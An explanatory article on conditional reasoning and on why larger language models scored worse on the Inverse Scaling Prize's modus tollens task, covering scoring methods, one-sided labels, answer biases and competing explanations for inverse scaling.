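# Why bigger language models sometimes reason worse on simple deductive tasks

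## Conditionals, valid arguments and how language models are tested

Deductive reasoning means drawing conclusions that must be true if the assumptions are true. Much of it involves conditionals, sentences of the form "if p, then q", and psychologists have long used short conditional arguments to study how people think. Researchers now test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the same arguments. Larger models usually do better than smaller ones on tests of language and knowledge, but on a few simple logic tests they have done worse, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling.

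### Four arguments from one conditional

The part of a conditional after "if" is the antecedent (p), and the part after "then" is the consequent (q). *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) uses the example "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was at the wedding." Adding one more fact, about whether Mary or Sue was there, gives one of four arguments.

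| Form | Added premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modus ponens (MP) | Mary was at the wedding. | Sue was at the wedding. | Yes |
| Modus tollens (MT) | Sue was not at the wedding. | Mary was not at the wedding. | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent (AC) | Sue was at the wedding. | Mary was at the wedding. | No |
| Denying the antecedent (DA) | Mary was not at the wedding. | Sue was not at the wedding. | No |

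The Latin names mean "method of affirming" and "method of denying", as University of Minnesota Libraries' *Evaluating Deductive Logic* explains. The English names describe what the added premise does.

To see why MP and MT work while AC and DA fail, it helps to list the four possible ways the wedding could have gone. The truth table below shows whether the conditional is true or false in each. It uses the material conditional, the "if" of logic textbooks, which is false only when p is true and q is false. Philosophers dispute whether the everyday "if" means the same thing.

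| What happened | p: Mary was there | q: Sue was there | If p, then q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both came | true | true | true |
| Only Mary came | true | false | false |
| Only Sue came | false | true | true |
| Neither came | false | false | true |

Newcomers often doubt the last two rows, where the conditional is true even though Mary never came. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives an example in which someone says of a figure nobody can see, "If it's a square, it has four sides." The remark is true whether the figure is a square, a rectangle or a triangle. Those three possibilities match the three rows marked "true".

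To test an argument, we cross out every row in which a premise is false and check the conclusion in the rows that remain. Houston Community College teaches this method with a separate table for each form. For MP, the conditional and Mary's presence leave only the row where both came, so Sue was there. For MT, the conditional removes the row where only Mary came, and Sue's absence removes the two rows where Sue came. Only the row where neither came remains, so Mary was not there.

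AC leaves two rows. If the conditional holds and Sue was at the wedding, either both came or Sue came alone, and the premises do not settle which. DA also leaves two rows, because if Mary was absent, either Sue came alone or neither came. Both arguments fail because the conditional guarantees that Sue comes if Mary does, but also allows Sue to come alone.

We can also derive MT without a truth table. Suppose that Mary was at the wedding. Then, by MP, Sue was there too. But Sue was not there, so the supposition is false. MT is therefore no less secure than MP, though deriving it this way requires supposing something that turns out to be false.

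### Valid, sound and acceptable

An argument is valid if its logical words, such as "if", "not", "or" and "some", are enough to guarantee that its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. The logic textbook *forall x* (Magnus, Button and colleagues, 2021) equivalently describes a valid argument as one with no counterexample, which is a case in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is not. Validity doesn't depend on names or subject matter, so Holliday and colleagues could write test questions with nonsense words. For example, this argument is valid even though nobody has opinions about flugels: if the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled; the flugel was not zargled; therefore the flugel was not blimmed.

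A valid argument can have false premises and an absurd conclusion. Magnus and colleagues give this example: oranges are either fruit or musical instruments; oranges are not fruit; therefore oranges are musical instruments. Logicians call a valid argument "sound" only if all its premises are true, so this one is not sound because its second premise is false.

The opposite case, an invalid argument that looks good, causes more trouble in testing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: every pope lives at the Vatican; John Paul II lives at the Vatican; therefore John Paul II is a pope. During his papacy the premises and conclusion were all true, and a reader may well accept the argument. But it has the form AC, and any Vatican resident who is not a pope shows that living there does not make someone a pope. Some invalid arguments even deserve acceptance.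 Magnus and colleagues point out that snow in Calgary every winter so far is a good reason to expect snow there next winter, although the argument is invalid because a winter without snow remains possible.

So a person who answers "yes" to "Can we infer that Mary was at the wedding?" may be judging the argument's logical form, or only judging that the conclusion is likely. Both answers get the same score if they are marked for validity.

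### What the words mean and what the speaker means

Premises can also mean something different in ordinary talk than in textbook logic. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, start from the sentence "some students passed". The literal reading, the meaning of the words alone, is true if at least one or two students passed, even if all of them did. Most listeners conclude that some students passed and others did not. This is the enriched reading, which is what a listener takes the speaker to mean beyond the literal reading.

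Khorsheed, Rashid and colleagues (2022), in *What second-language speakers can tell us about pragmatic processing*, explain the steps using the example of a professor who tells her students, "Some of you passed the exam." The students assume that she is sincere and as informative as she can be. If everyone had passed, "all of you" would have been more informative. She chose the weaker word, so presumably not everyone passed.

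In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) traced inferences of this kind to a cooperative principle, by which people expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires, including being truthful, relevant and informative enough. Listeners can then work out what a speaker means but has not literally said by asking what would make the remark cooperative.

The professor can easily take back the enriched part by adding "in fact, all of you did". She would be contradicting herself if "some" simply meant "some but not all". On a logic test, "not all students passed" follows from "some students passed" under the enriched reading but not under the literal one. Two people can therefore disagree about the answer without either of them making a mistake in reasoning, because they started from different premises.

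### How a language model learns, and what "bigger" means

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train the model on a large collection of text, typically from the internet. At each point in the text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable.

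The measure of error is the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A model that gave that token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 on it, while one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.30. Training lowers the average loss. Predicting a valid argument helps with this only to the extent that people tend to write valid arguments, and the same is true of a common mistake. Many models later go through fine-tuning, a further round of training that makes them better at following instructions.

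"Bigger" can mean more parameters, more training text, or more compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Doubling either the parameters or the text roughly doubles the compute. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, call a model larger if it had more training compute, whether from more parameters or more data. They also warn that model families mix parameters and data in different proportions, so comparing models from different families by compute alone can mislead. Comparing small and large models within one family is safer.

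The models in their work were trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 operations. By 2025 the largest training runs had likely passed 10^26, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is a thousand times as many operations as the largest model in their work used.

As models grow, their loss falls according to a power law, meaning roughly that each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the loss by the same proportion. This regularity is a large part of why developers have kept building bigger models. But loss measures how well a model predicts text on average, and performance on any particular task can follow a different pattern.

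### Turning a yes/no question into a score

The text that a model receives is its prompt. A prompt for the wedding example could contain the two premises of MT, then the question "Can we infer that Mary was not at the wedding?", and end with the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to everything that might come next, including "Yes" and "No". Suppose "Yes" gets 0.30 and "No" gets 0.10, with the remaining 0.60 spread over other continuations. The tester ignores the others and rescales the two that matter so that they sum to 1:

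$$P_{\text{rescaled}}(\text{Yes}) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})} = \frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.10} = 0.75$$

"Yes" has the higher probability, so it counts as the model's answer even though the model has not written anything. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the same rule for any number of options, taking the one with the highest probability as the answer. If an option is several tokens long, the tester multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, or equivalently adds their logarithms. Long options tend to score lower under this rule, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) divides the sum of the logarithms by the option's length.

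This method gives two kinds of score. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the right option gets the higher probability. The loss that McKenzie and colleagues used is finer-grained because it is the negative logarithm of the right answer's rescaled probability. With the numbers above, the loss is about 0.29 if "Yes" is right and about 1.39 if "No" is right.

Accuracy can exaggerate small changes. If a model's rescaled probability for the right answer falls from 0.51 to 0.49, its answer goes from right to wrong, just as it would if the probability fell from 0.99 to 0.01. If a test consists of hundreds of questions with nearly the same wording, a slight bias towards one word can change most of the answers at once.

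*In Case You Missed It* (2024) mentions two advantages of comparing probabilities over letting the model reply. The method gives meaningful results even for models that have had only basic training in text prediction, and it guarantees that the model writes no reasoning before it answers. But many companies do not let outsiders see their models' probabilities, so testers of those models have to work from written answers. Holliday and colleagues, for instance, asked a model the same question up to twenty times and counted how often it answered "yes".

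### Prompts, written reasoning and reasoning models

A zero-shot prompt contains the question and no worked examples. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before the question. For the wedding question, these might be two or three other conditional arguments, each followed by its correct answer. The examples don't change the model's parameters. They only add to the text the model continues, but they can show what sort of answer the tester wants.

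A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to work through the problem before answering. Researchers call the resulting written reasoning a chain of thought or a trace. It can change the answer because every token the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. Once that text contains "Suppose Mary was there. Then Sue was there too. But Sue was not there", the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" may be quite different from what they were straight after the question.

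Reasoning models build this habit in. Their developers train them to write out extended reasoning before they answer, and users can often control how much, by switching the reasoning off, capping its length in tokens or choosing a level of effort. Probability scoring still works here. Kou and colleagues let a model write its reasoning, supply the opening words of the answer themselves, and then compare the two options:

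$$L = \log \frac{P(\text{enriched answer})}{P(\text{literal answer})}$$

A positive value means the model favours the enriched reading, a negative value means it favours the literal one, and zero means an even split. Researchers can take the same measurement partway through the reasoning by cutting the text short and asking for an answer at that point.

One question in McKenzie and colleagues' collection has two premises: if John has a pet, then John has a dog, and John doesn't have a dog. The model must choose whether it is correct to conclude that John doesn't have a pet. The conclusion is valid by modus tollens. In most of the model families they tested, the small models correctly chose "Yes", but the large ones, which were better at predicting text, chose "No".

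## Inverse scaling and the modus tollens test

The pet-and-dog question comes from a contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran in 2022 to find tasks on which bigger language models do worse. It is the best-known evidence that models can get worse at deduction as they get bigger. But every question in the test has the same right answer, which makes the scores harder to interpret than they look.

### What counts as inverse scaling

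McKenzie and colleagues define inverse scaling as performance on a task getting worse while loss on the original training objective gets better. Take two models from one family, the second trained with more compute than the first. If L is a model's loss on ordinary text and A is its performance on the task, inverse scaling means that

$$L_2 < L_1 \quad \text{and} \quad A_2 < A_1$$

The first condition excludes cases in which the larger model is worse overall, for instance because its training went wrong. The second condition can hold over one range of model sizes and fail over another. On some tasks, performance falls as models grow and then recovers in still larger ones, which researchers call U-shaped scaling. We therefore can't predict how a larger model will do from a fall between two smaller ones.

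### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The contest ran from June 27 to October 27, 2022, according to the organisers' announcement of the second-round winners, *Inverse Scaling Prize*. Anyone could enter by submitting at least 300 questions with their correct answers, an explanation of why the task mattered, and a plot of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models did on it.

Entrants who tune their questions on GPT-3 may end up with questions that only GPT-3 gets wrong. The organisers guarded against this by running each entry on models entrants could not use, including Anthropic's research models and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla families. Training compute varied by a factor of more than 100,000 across all the families.

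The organisers received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 of them third prizes of $5,000 each. One winning task told the model to redefine π as 462 and then asked for π's first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3. Nobody won a second prize ($20,000) or the grand prize ($100,000). McKenzie and colleagues explain that many entries showed inverse scaling but did not make a convincing case that the failure would matter in the real world.

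### The modus tollens task

Sicong Huang and Daniel Wurgaft, of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, won a second-round prize with a set of 1,236 modus tollens questions. The published example, the pet-and-dog question, lists the two premises as numbered statements, gives the conclusion, and ends with "Question: Is the conclusion correct?" and "Answer:".

Huang and Wurgaft predicted that models would struggle with modus tollens as people do, and that larger models would make more mistakes. In every model family that the organisers tested during the contest, the smaller models consistently scored near 100% and the larger ones near 0%, with few scores in between. McKenzie and colleagues later found grammatical errors in fewer than 10% of the questions, but removing those questions barely changed the results.

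Most of these models were base models, trained only to predict text. The same fall appeared in models that developers had tuned on human feedback to make them more helpful. Anthropic had tuned one family by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce text that scores well with a second model built to predict human preferences. OpenAI had tuned another family, called FeedME, on model-written samples that human evaluators had rated highly. However, Anthropic's tuned models were designed for dialogue input, and the testers gave them the plain prompt.

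Results for two more sets of models came out after the contest. OpenAI shared scores for GPT-4 and an early fine-tuned version of it, and both were nearly perfect. GPT-4's training compute is unknown, so these scores can't be placed on the curve. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested four sizes of Google's PaLM, the largest trained with about five times the compute of any model in the contest. They used the contest's prompts and scoring, and also tried adding one solved example to the prompt, first with only its answer and then with the reasoning written out.

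| PaLM accuracy (%) | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No example | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
| One solved example | 100.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 78.4 |
| Same example with reasoning | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.99 |

With no example, accuracy falls sharply between the first two sizes and then rises, but the largest model still scores below the smallest. In the second row, each prompt included one solved example whose answer was "Yes", which was also the correct answer to the question being asked. Even so, the 8-billion-parameter model still answered "No" every time, and the 62-billion-parameter model did so more often than it had without the example. One example was not enough to overcome their tendency to answer "No". By contrast, McKenzie and colleagues found that giving models up to 72 solved examples improved the scaling trend in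 the model families where they tried it.

### A test on which every answer is "Yes"

All 1,236 questions are valid modus tollens arguments, so the right answer is always "Yes". McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and think it probably explains why the scores are nearly always close to 100% or 0%, since a bias towards one answer affects every question in the same way.

On a test of 100 valid arguments, a model that always answers "Yes" would score 100% and a model that always answers "No" would score 0%, even though both ignore the arguments. If the test also included 100 invalid arguments, for which the right answer is "No", each model would get half the answers right and score 50%.

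| | 100 valid arguments | 100 valid and 100 invalid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always "Yes" | 100% | 50% |
| Always "No" | 0% | 50% |
| Always right | 100% | 100% |

The Prize test had only the first column, so a score of 100% doesn't show whether a small model was reasoning correctly or just answering "Yes". The second seems much more likely for a model with a few million parameters.

A score of 0% is also ambiguous. Suppose a large model gives "Yes" a rescaled probability of 0.45 on every valid argument and 0.05 on every invalid one. These probabilities separate the two kinds perfectly, but "No" is always more likely, so the model would score 0% on the Prize test and only 50% on the balanced test. To detect the model's ability, a tester would have to compare its probabilities on valid and invalid arguments, which requires a test that includes both.

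Some models say "Yes" to nearly everything. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on short arguments containing words such as "probably" and "might", with written reasoning turned off wherever possible. For example, inferring "might be at the party" from "probably at the party" is valid, but the reverse is not. The table gives the results for Alibaba's Qwen 3 family on questions phrased without negation, and the last column is the simple average of the other two.

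| Qwen 3 model | Valid arguments (%) | Invalid arguments (%) | Average (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 99.7 | 3.0 | 51 |
| 1.7 billion | 83.5 | 13.8 | 49 |
| 4 billion | 46.7 | 98.6 | 73 |
| 8 billion | 92.5 | 38.6 | 66 |
| 14 billion | 47.2 | 72.9 | 60 |
| 32 billion | 81.3 | 82.7 | 82 |

The smallest of the six models is the most accurate on valid arguments, and accuracy on them halves between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. A test of only these arguments could have suggested inverse scaling over that range. Results on the invalid arguments show that the smallest model was accepting almost everything, and that the 4-billion model was better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. These are not modus tollens questions, so they don't prove that the same thing happened in 2022, but they show that a test with only valid arguments can make an improvement look like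 a decline.

Hasan and colleagues propose reporting a "competence floor", the lower of a model's accuracy on questions whose right answer is "Yes" and its accuracy on questions whose right answer is "No". A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5. Leaving out negated questions, such as "Is it false that...?", raised that number only to 10.

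There is similar reason to doubt base models' reasoning even when they write out the conclusion themselves. *Position* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave such models the conditional "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" with a second premise and let them continue the text. Given that Ann had lunch, the models usually concluded that Sam made dinner, which is valid. But they also usually concluded that Ann had lunch when told that Sam made dinner, which is affirming the consequent. A tester who used only the first kind of prompt would have concluded that the models could apply modus ponens.

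McKenzie and colleagues also tested Anthropic's base models at 15 points in training, from about 30 million tokens to 400 billion. On modus tollens, accuracy flipped several times at every model size. They suggest that the one-sided labels may be the cause here too. A model's final score may therefore depend partly on when its training stopped.

Still, a random lean towards one word can't fully explain the result, because we would then expect some model families to move from "No" to "Yes" as they grew. In the contest all of them moved from "Yes" to "No", although different companies had trained them on different text. The test therefore shows that something about larger models of that period made them favour "No" after this type of prompt, but not that they had become worse at recognising valid arguments.

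We also can't be sure what the "No" meant. McKenzie and colleagues describe the wrong answer as the exact opposite of the valid conclusion, as though it meant that John does have a pet. But "No" is also the natural answer for someone who thinks the conclusion hasn't been shown, or who doubts the first statement because many pet owners have cats. The question is whether the conclusion is "correct", and the prompt has no instruction to take the statements as true.

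### The crowd workers and the human mistake

Huang and Wurgaft presented their result as evidence that larger models "make logical fallacies that humans tend to make". McKenzie and colleagues similarly classified the task under "unwanted imitation", meaning that the training text probably contains many incorrect uses of modus tollens and that larger models are better at reproducing them.

The contest's organisers had workers from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, answer a random sample of at least 50 questions from each winning task. On modus tollens, the workers agreed with the official answer 98.8% of the time. If people tend to get this inference wrong, that high agreement needs explaining.

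Part of the answer is that the check was meant to confirm that the labels were right. Anyone can produce inverse scaling by swapping the labels on easy true/false questions, because better models will then score worse. The organisers wanted to rule this out, so they let the workers use the internet, where anyone who looked up modus tollens would find that it is valid. The 98.8% is therefore evidence that the labels are defensible, but it is very little evidence of how people reason unaided. The one-sided labels also weaken the result, since a worker who agreed with every conclusion would have scored 100%.

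Unaided people did worse in an experiment reported in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (Wang and Shi, 2025), answering 62.8% of modus tollens questions correctly, against 90.1% for modus ponens. This supports the idea that modus tollens is hard for people, but it doesn't fit the models' scores very well. If a model imitated these people exactly and gave the correct answer, "Yes", a rescaled probability of 0.63 on every question, it would score 100%, because "Yes" would always be the more probable answer. To score near 0% by imitation, the model would need training text in which the mistaken answer is more common than the right one in similar contexts. That is possible, but neither the contest nor the human experiment shows it.

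### Modus tollens in models of 2025 and 2026

Recent models have little trouble with plain modus tollens. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave the Prize questions to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, varying how much reasoning each model wrote before answering. All three stayed above 98% at every setting, including with Claude's extended reasoning switched off. The questions were the same, so this result has the same weakness as the original, and a model that always said "Yes" would have done slightly better.

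*Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, September 2026) provides stronger evidence. It tested Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-4-12B, both small by 2026 standards, with written reasoning turned off. The 10,720 short arguments were divided equally among two valid forms (modus ponens and modus tollens) and two invalid ones (affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent). The models had to indicate with a single digit whether the conclusion "necessarily follow[s] from the premises". This wording removes most of the doubt about what counts as a correct answer.

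The two models averaged 99% accuracy on familiar wordings such as "if... then", 97% on other wordings such as "whenever", and 97% when nonsense words replaced the ordinary ones. Always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. Kean and Boix-Adsera don't give a separate figure for modus tollens, but about a quarter of the questions are modus tollens, so even if all the errors in a 97% score fell on them, the models would have got about 88% of them right. PaLM's 8-billion-parameter model, about the size of the smaller of these two, scored 0% on the Prize questions in 2022.

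Modus tollens gets even harder when the sentences are less plain. Wang and Shi used a balanced set of 24,000 questions, built from sentences such as "If Jane isn't watching a show, then John is reading a book". Given that John isn't reading, the right conclusion is that Jane is watching, so the reader also has to undo a negation. A third of the questions were plain, a third added "must" and a third added "may". On a sample of them, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got 77.5% of the modus tollens questions right and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got 91.9%. All of o1's modus tollens errors were on sentences with "must", and it made no mistakes on any of the plain questions.

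Wang and Shi also tested older open-weight models, scoring each by the average rescaled probability it assigned to the right answer. Modus tollens was the hardest valid form for most of them. In Meta's Llama 2 family, the modus tollens score rose with size, from 31.5% at 7 billion parameters to 39.3% at 13 billion and 51.8% at 70 billion, the opposite of what the Prize found. Between two models from the French company Mistral, it fell from 28.0% in the smaller to 2.3% in the larger. The larger Mistral model scored 87.3% on modus ponens, so it wasn't simply answering "No" to everything. The Prize test could not have distinguished its specific problem with modus tollens from a general bias toward "No".

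Language models still had trouble in 2026 with modus tollens when a premise included "probably". One argument Hasan and colleagues tested was this: if Savir goes to the party, so does Ashwin; Ashwin is probably not going; therefore Savir is probably not going. Across all 29 models and all phrasings of the question, accuracy was 54.7%, compared with 69.5% for the matching version of modus ponens.

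Inverse scaling hasn't disappeared either. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports it in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. With written reasoning turned off, the researchers found 132 cases in which a smaller model answered at least ten more questions correctly than a larger one on the same set.

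## Explanations of why accuracy fell as models grew

On the Prize's modus tollens questions, smaller models chose "Yes", which was always the right answer, and larger ones chose "No". There are four main explanations. Larger models may copy mistakes that people make, do an easier task instead of the one in the prompt, favor the word "No" after this kind of question, or rely on what they learned in training instead of on the premises. More than one explanation could be true, but they predict different results on other arguments, so we can compare them.

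### Copying human mistakes

McKenzie and colleagues think larger models probably do worse because they imitate human mistakes more closely. A small model learns only the most common patterns in what people write, while a larger one can also learn which mistakes tend to follow which kinds of premises. If people who write about modus tollens arguments usually reject them, a model that predicts their text better will also give the wrong answer, "No", a higher probability.

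There is good evidence that this happens elsewhere. The benchmark TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, such as what to take for a viral infection. The true answer is rest and fluids, and a popular false one is antibiotics. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) tested the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text. Larger models did worse on TruthfulQA, and accuracy also fell during training. A related effect occurs in computer code. McKenzie and colleagues cite work on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, which found that subtle bugs in the prompt made larger models' code worse by a wider margin, compared with what the same models wrote after clean prompts. Code with some bugs usually has more, so a model predicts such code more accurately by adding bugs of its own.

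However, Michaelov and Bergen also tested the Pythia models on the Prize's modus tollens questions and found no clear pattern. McKenzie and colleagues put modus tollens and TruthfulQA in the same category, so we would expect similar results if imitation caused accuracy to fall on both. Accuracy on modus tollens may fall only in models larger than the largest Pythia model, though accuracy on TruthfulQA had already fallen by that size.

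If the imitation explanation is right, models should also accept more invalid arguments as they become better at predicting people, because people accept many of them. We can check this against the experiments by Wang and Shi. The table shows how often people answered "Yes" and the average rescaled probability that models gave to "Yes". The right answer is "Yes" for modus ponens (MP) and modus tollens (MT), and "No" for affirming the consequent (AC) and denying the antecedent (DA).

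| "Yes" answers (%) | MP | MT | AC | DA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 90.1 | 62.8 | 77.5 | 58.9 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 14.7 | 31.5 | 54.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 58.1 | 39.3 | 56.4 | 40.9 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 84.5 | 51.8 | 61.1 | 30.6 |
| Mistral, smaller | 66.3 | 28.0 | 34.7 | 6.1 |
| Mistral, larger | 87.3 | 2.3 | 35.2 | 18.7 |

As Llama 2 grows, its answers become more like people's on modus ponens, modus tollens and affirming the consequent, and less like people's on denying the antecedent. This fits the imitation explanation fairly well, but Llama 2 also got better at modus tollens as it grew, so there is no drop in accuracy there to explain. The larger Mistral model did get worse at modus tollens, but its answers there are much less like people's than the smaller model's, so imitation explains that drop poorly. This is only a rough test, because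 the people in the experiment didn't write the models' training text.

### Doing an easier task instead

Accuracy may also have fallen because the questions contain a distractor task, which is easier than the real task and gives a different answer. The clearest example is NeQA, a Prize-winning set of multiple-choice questions with a "not" added. In one question, the model must complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". The right answer is "pigeon", but a model that ignores the "not" will choose "dog".

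McKenzie et al. and Wei et al. describe three stages. Small models can neither answer the ordinary question nor account for the "not", so they guess. Medium-sized models can answer the ordinary question but don't account for the "not", so they do worse than guessing. Large models can do both and get the answer right. Accuracy therefore falls and then rises as models grow, a pattern called U-shaped scaling.

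We can write this as a formula. Let a be the model's accuracy on the ordinary questions, and n the share of negated questions on which it takes account of the "not". If these are independent, its accuracy on the negated questions is

$$A = n\,a + (1-n)(1-a)$$

The first term covers questions where the model accounts for the "not" and has the facts right. The second covers questions where it ignores the "not" and has the facts wrong, so the two mistakes cancel out. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work.

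| Model | Ordinary questions (a) | Takes account of "not" (n) | Negated questions (A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Large | 95% | 95% | 90.5% |

The medium model knows far more than the small one and scores much lower because of it.

In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) separately measured how well OpenAI's GPT-3 models answered ordinary questions and how well they told a negated question from the original. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose steadily with model size. The ability to recognize negation stayed low and then jumped, and with better prompts the jump came at a smaller size. When the prompt contained only the question, larger models did worse on negated questions. With a hint in the prompt, accuracy fell and then rose with size, and with worked examples that included reasoning, it rose throughout.

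The right answers were evenly split between A and B, so a preference for one letter can't explain these results. But Zhang and colleagues drew their 100 test questions from a set where larger models clearly did better on the ordinary versions. They did this to make the pattern easier to see, and it may be less clear on the full set of 1,718 questions.

Wei and colleagues found a similar reversal in Google's PaLM models. On NeQA, the four sizes scored 43.7%, 46.3%, 29.0% and 40.0%, from smallest to largest, so the largest model recovered part of the drop but still did worse than guessing. Across all 11 Prize tasks, they classed six as U-shaped, four as still getting worse and one as improving throughout. McKenzie and colleagues note that on three of the six, including NeQA, the largest PaLM model scored below small ones.

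Accuracy recovered in later models on some tasks, as the three-stage account predicts. On Hindsight Neglect, which involves judging whether a bet was a good idea regardless of how it turned out, accuracy fell through three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. Accuracy on modus tollens also recovered, and small models from 2026 handle it well even on balanced tests. However, developers also changed how they train models over those years, so greater scale may not be the only reason for the recovery.

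The distractor account is harder to apply to modus tollens because we don't know what the easier task is. Wei and colleagues call their list of distractors speculative. For modus tollens they suggest producing the most likely answer and replicating common human errors, which repeats the imitation explanation. To be a separate explanation, the distractor account needs an easier task that gives "No" on valid modus tollens arguments.

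The larger model may be checking only whether the second premise matches the "if" part of the conditional, answering "Yes" if it does and "No" otherwise. This rule gives the right answer for modus ponens, affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent, but the wrong one for modus tollens. The larger Mistral model's answers roughly fit this pattern, with 87% "Yes" on modus ponens and much less on the other three. This is a conjecture from one pair of models, but it is easy to test by checking whether models reject modus tollens as well as the invalid arguments.

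The account also has to explain why the smallest models scored near 100% on the Prize questions when they should have been guessing. The labels are one-sided, so a model with no relevant ability may still score well if it tends to give the more common answer regardless of the question.

### Below-chance dips during training

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, October 2026) shows in detail how a model can get worse before it gets better. The study had models complete unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence stops just as John is handing someone a drink. The next word should be "Mary", but for a period early in training, models give a higher probability to "John", the name that appears twice. During this period, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model's accuracy fell to 31.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while its loss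 on ordinary text kept falling.

Dahiya and Blondin looked for the cause in the model's attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model makes its prediction. They measured the preference as

$$D = \log \frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})}$$

which is negative when the model prefers the wrong name. They found a group of heads that copy the repeated name forward. To test whether these heads did harm, they replaced each head's output with its average output on sentences without a repeated name. D rose in all four models they tried, by between 0.18 and 0.80. They also changed which name these heads read at its first mention, leaving the rest of the sentence alone. The heads then supported the new name, which is evidence that they really were copying.

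The fully trained model has another head that lowers the probability of the repeated name. At the low point, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John". A thousand training steps later, it gave 85%. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's parameters from the end of training into the early model. In the 160-million-parameter model, this raised D from −0.75 to +0.85, compared with +3.79 at the end of training. Across three model sizes, this one change closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and final models.

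Accuracy dipped because the models learned to copy a name before they learned when not to copy it. The evidence for this is strong because changing the models' components changed their answers.

Dahiya and Blondin also trained tiny models on sequences of three symbols. The right answer was usually the last symbol, but if the last symbol repeated the first, the right answer was the middle one. These exceptions made up between 2% and 10% of the training examples. All ten models dipped below chance on the exceptions, so a common rule with a rarer exception is enough to produce a dip. Modus tollens might fit the same pattern, with reasoning forwards from "if" to "then" as the common rule, and reasoning backwards as something that models learn later.

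But none of the experiments used a logic task, and there are reasons to doubt that the result applies to logic. The dips happened early in the training of a single model, while the Prize compared fully trained models of different sizes. Dips also don't happen on every task. When the task was choosing a verb to match its subject, the corresponding intervention had a small effect in the same direction throughout training. And when McKenzie and colleagues tracked modus tollens through training, accuracy flipped several times instead of falling and recovering once. To show that the result holds for logic, researchers would need to find the components that push a model towards "No" on modus tollens, and then show that changing those components corrects its answers.

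### A growing preference for "No"

The scores could also have fallen because larger models lean towards "No" after this type of question, whatever the argument. Suppose that a model's choice depends on a general lean towards "Yes", b, and on how much it responds to validity, s:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})} = \begin{cases} b + s & \text{if the argument is valid} \\ b - s & \text{if it is invalid} \end{cases}$$

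Suppose s is 1 in both a small and a large model, so that they are equally good at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. If b is 2 in the small model and −2 in the large one, the small model answers "Yes" to every argument and the large one answers "No" to every argument. Accuracy would fall from 100% to 0% on valid arguments and rise from 0% to 100% on invalid ones, with no change in the ability to reason.

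This fits the Prize's all-or-nothing scores. Recent models also have such preferences. Hasan and colleagues found that most of the models they tested in 2026 had a fixed bias towards either "Yes" or "No" that their overall accuracy concealed. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models, like people answering surveys, tend to agree with whatever the question suggests. It found that they tend to answer "no" instead, regardless of what "no" means in context. When yes/no prompts replaced neutral ones, Mistral-Small-24B gave 181% more correct negative answers, but also 49% more wrong ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the increases were 92% and 12%. These models come from different families, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the bias grows with size.

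The wording of a question also affects how models answer. Wang and Shi estimated that models gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.58 when the sentences were plain, but only 0.25 when they contained "must". A preference for "No" could therefore be specific to the Prize's wording.

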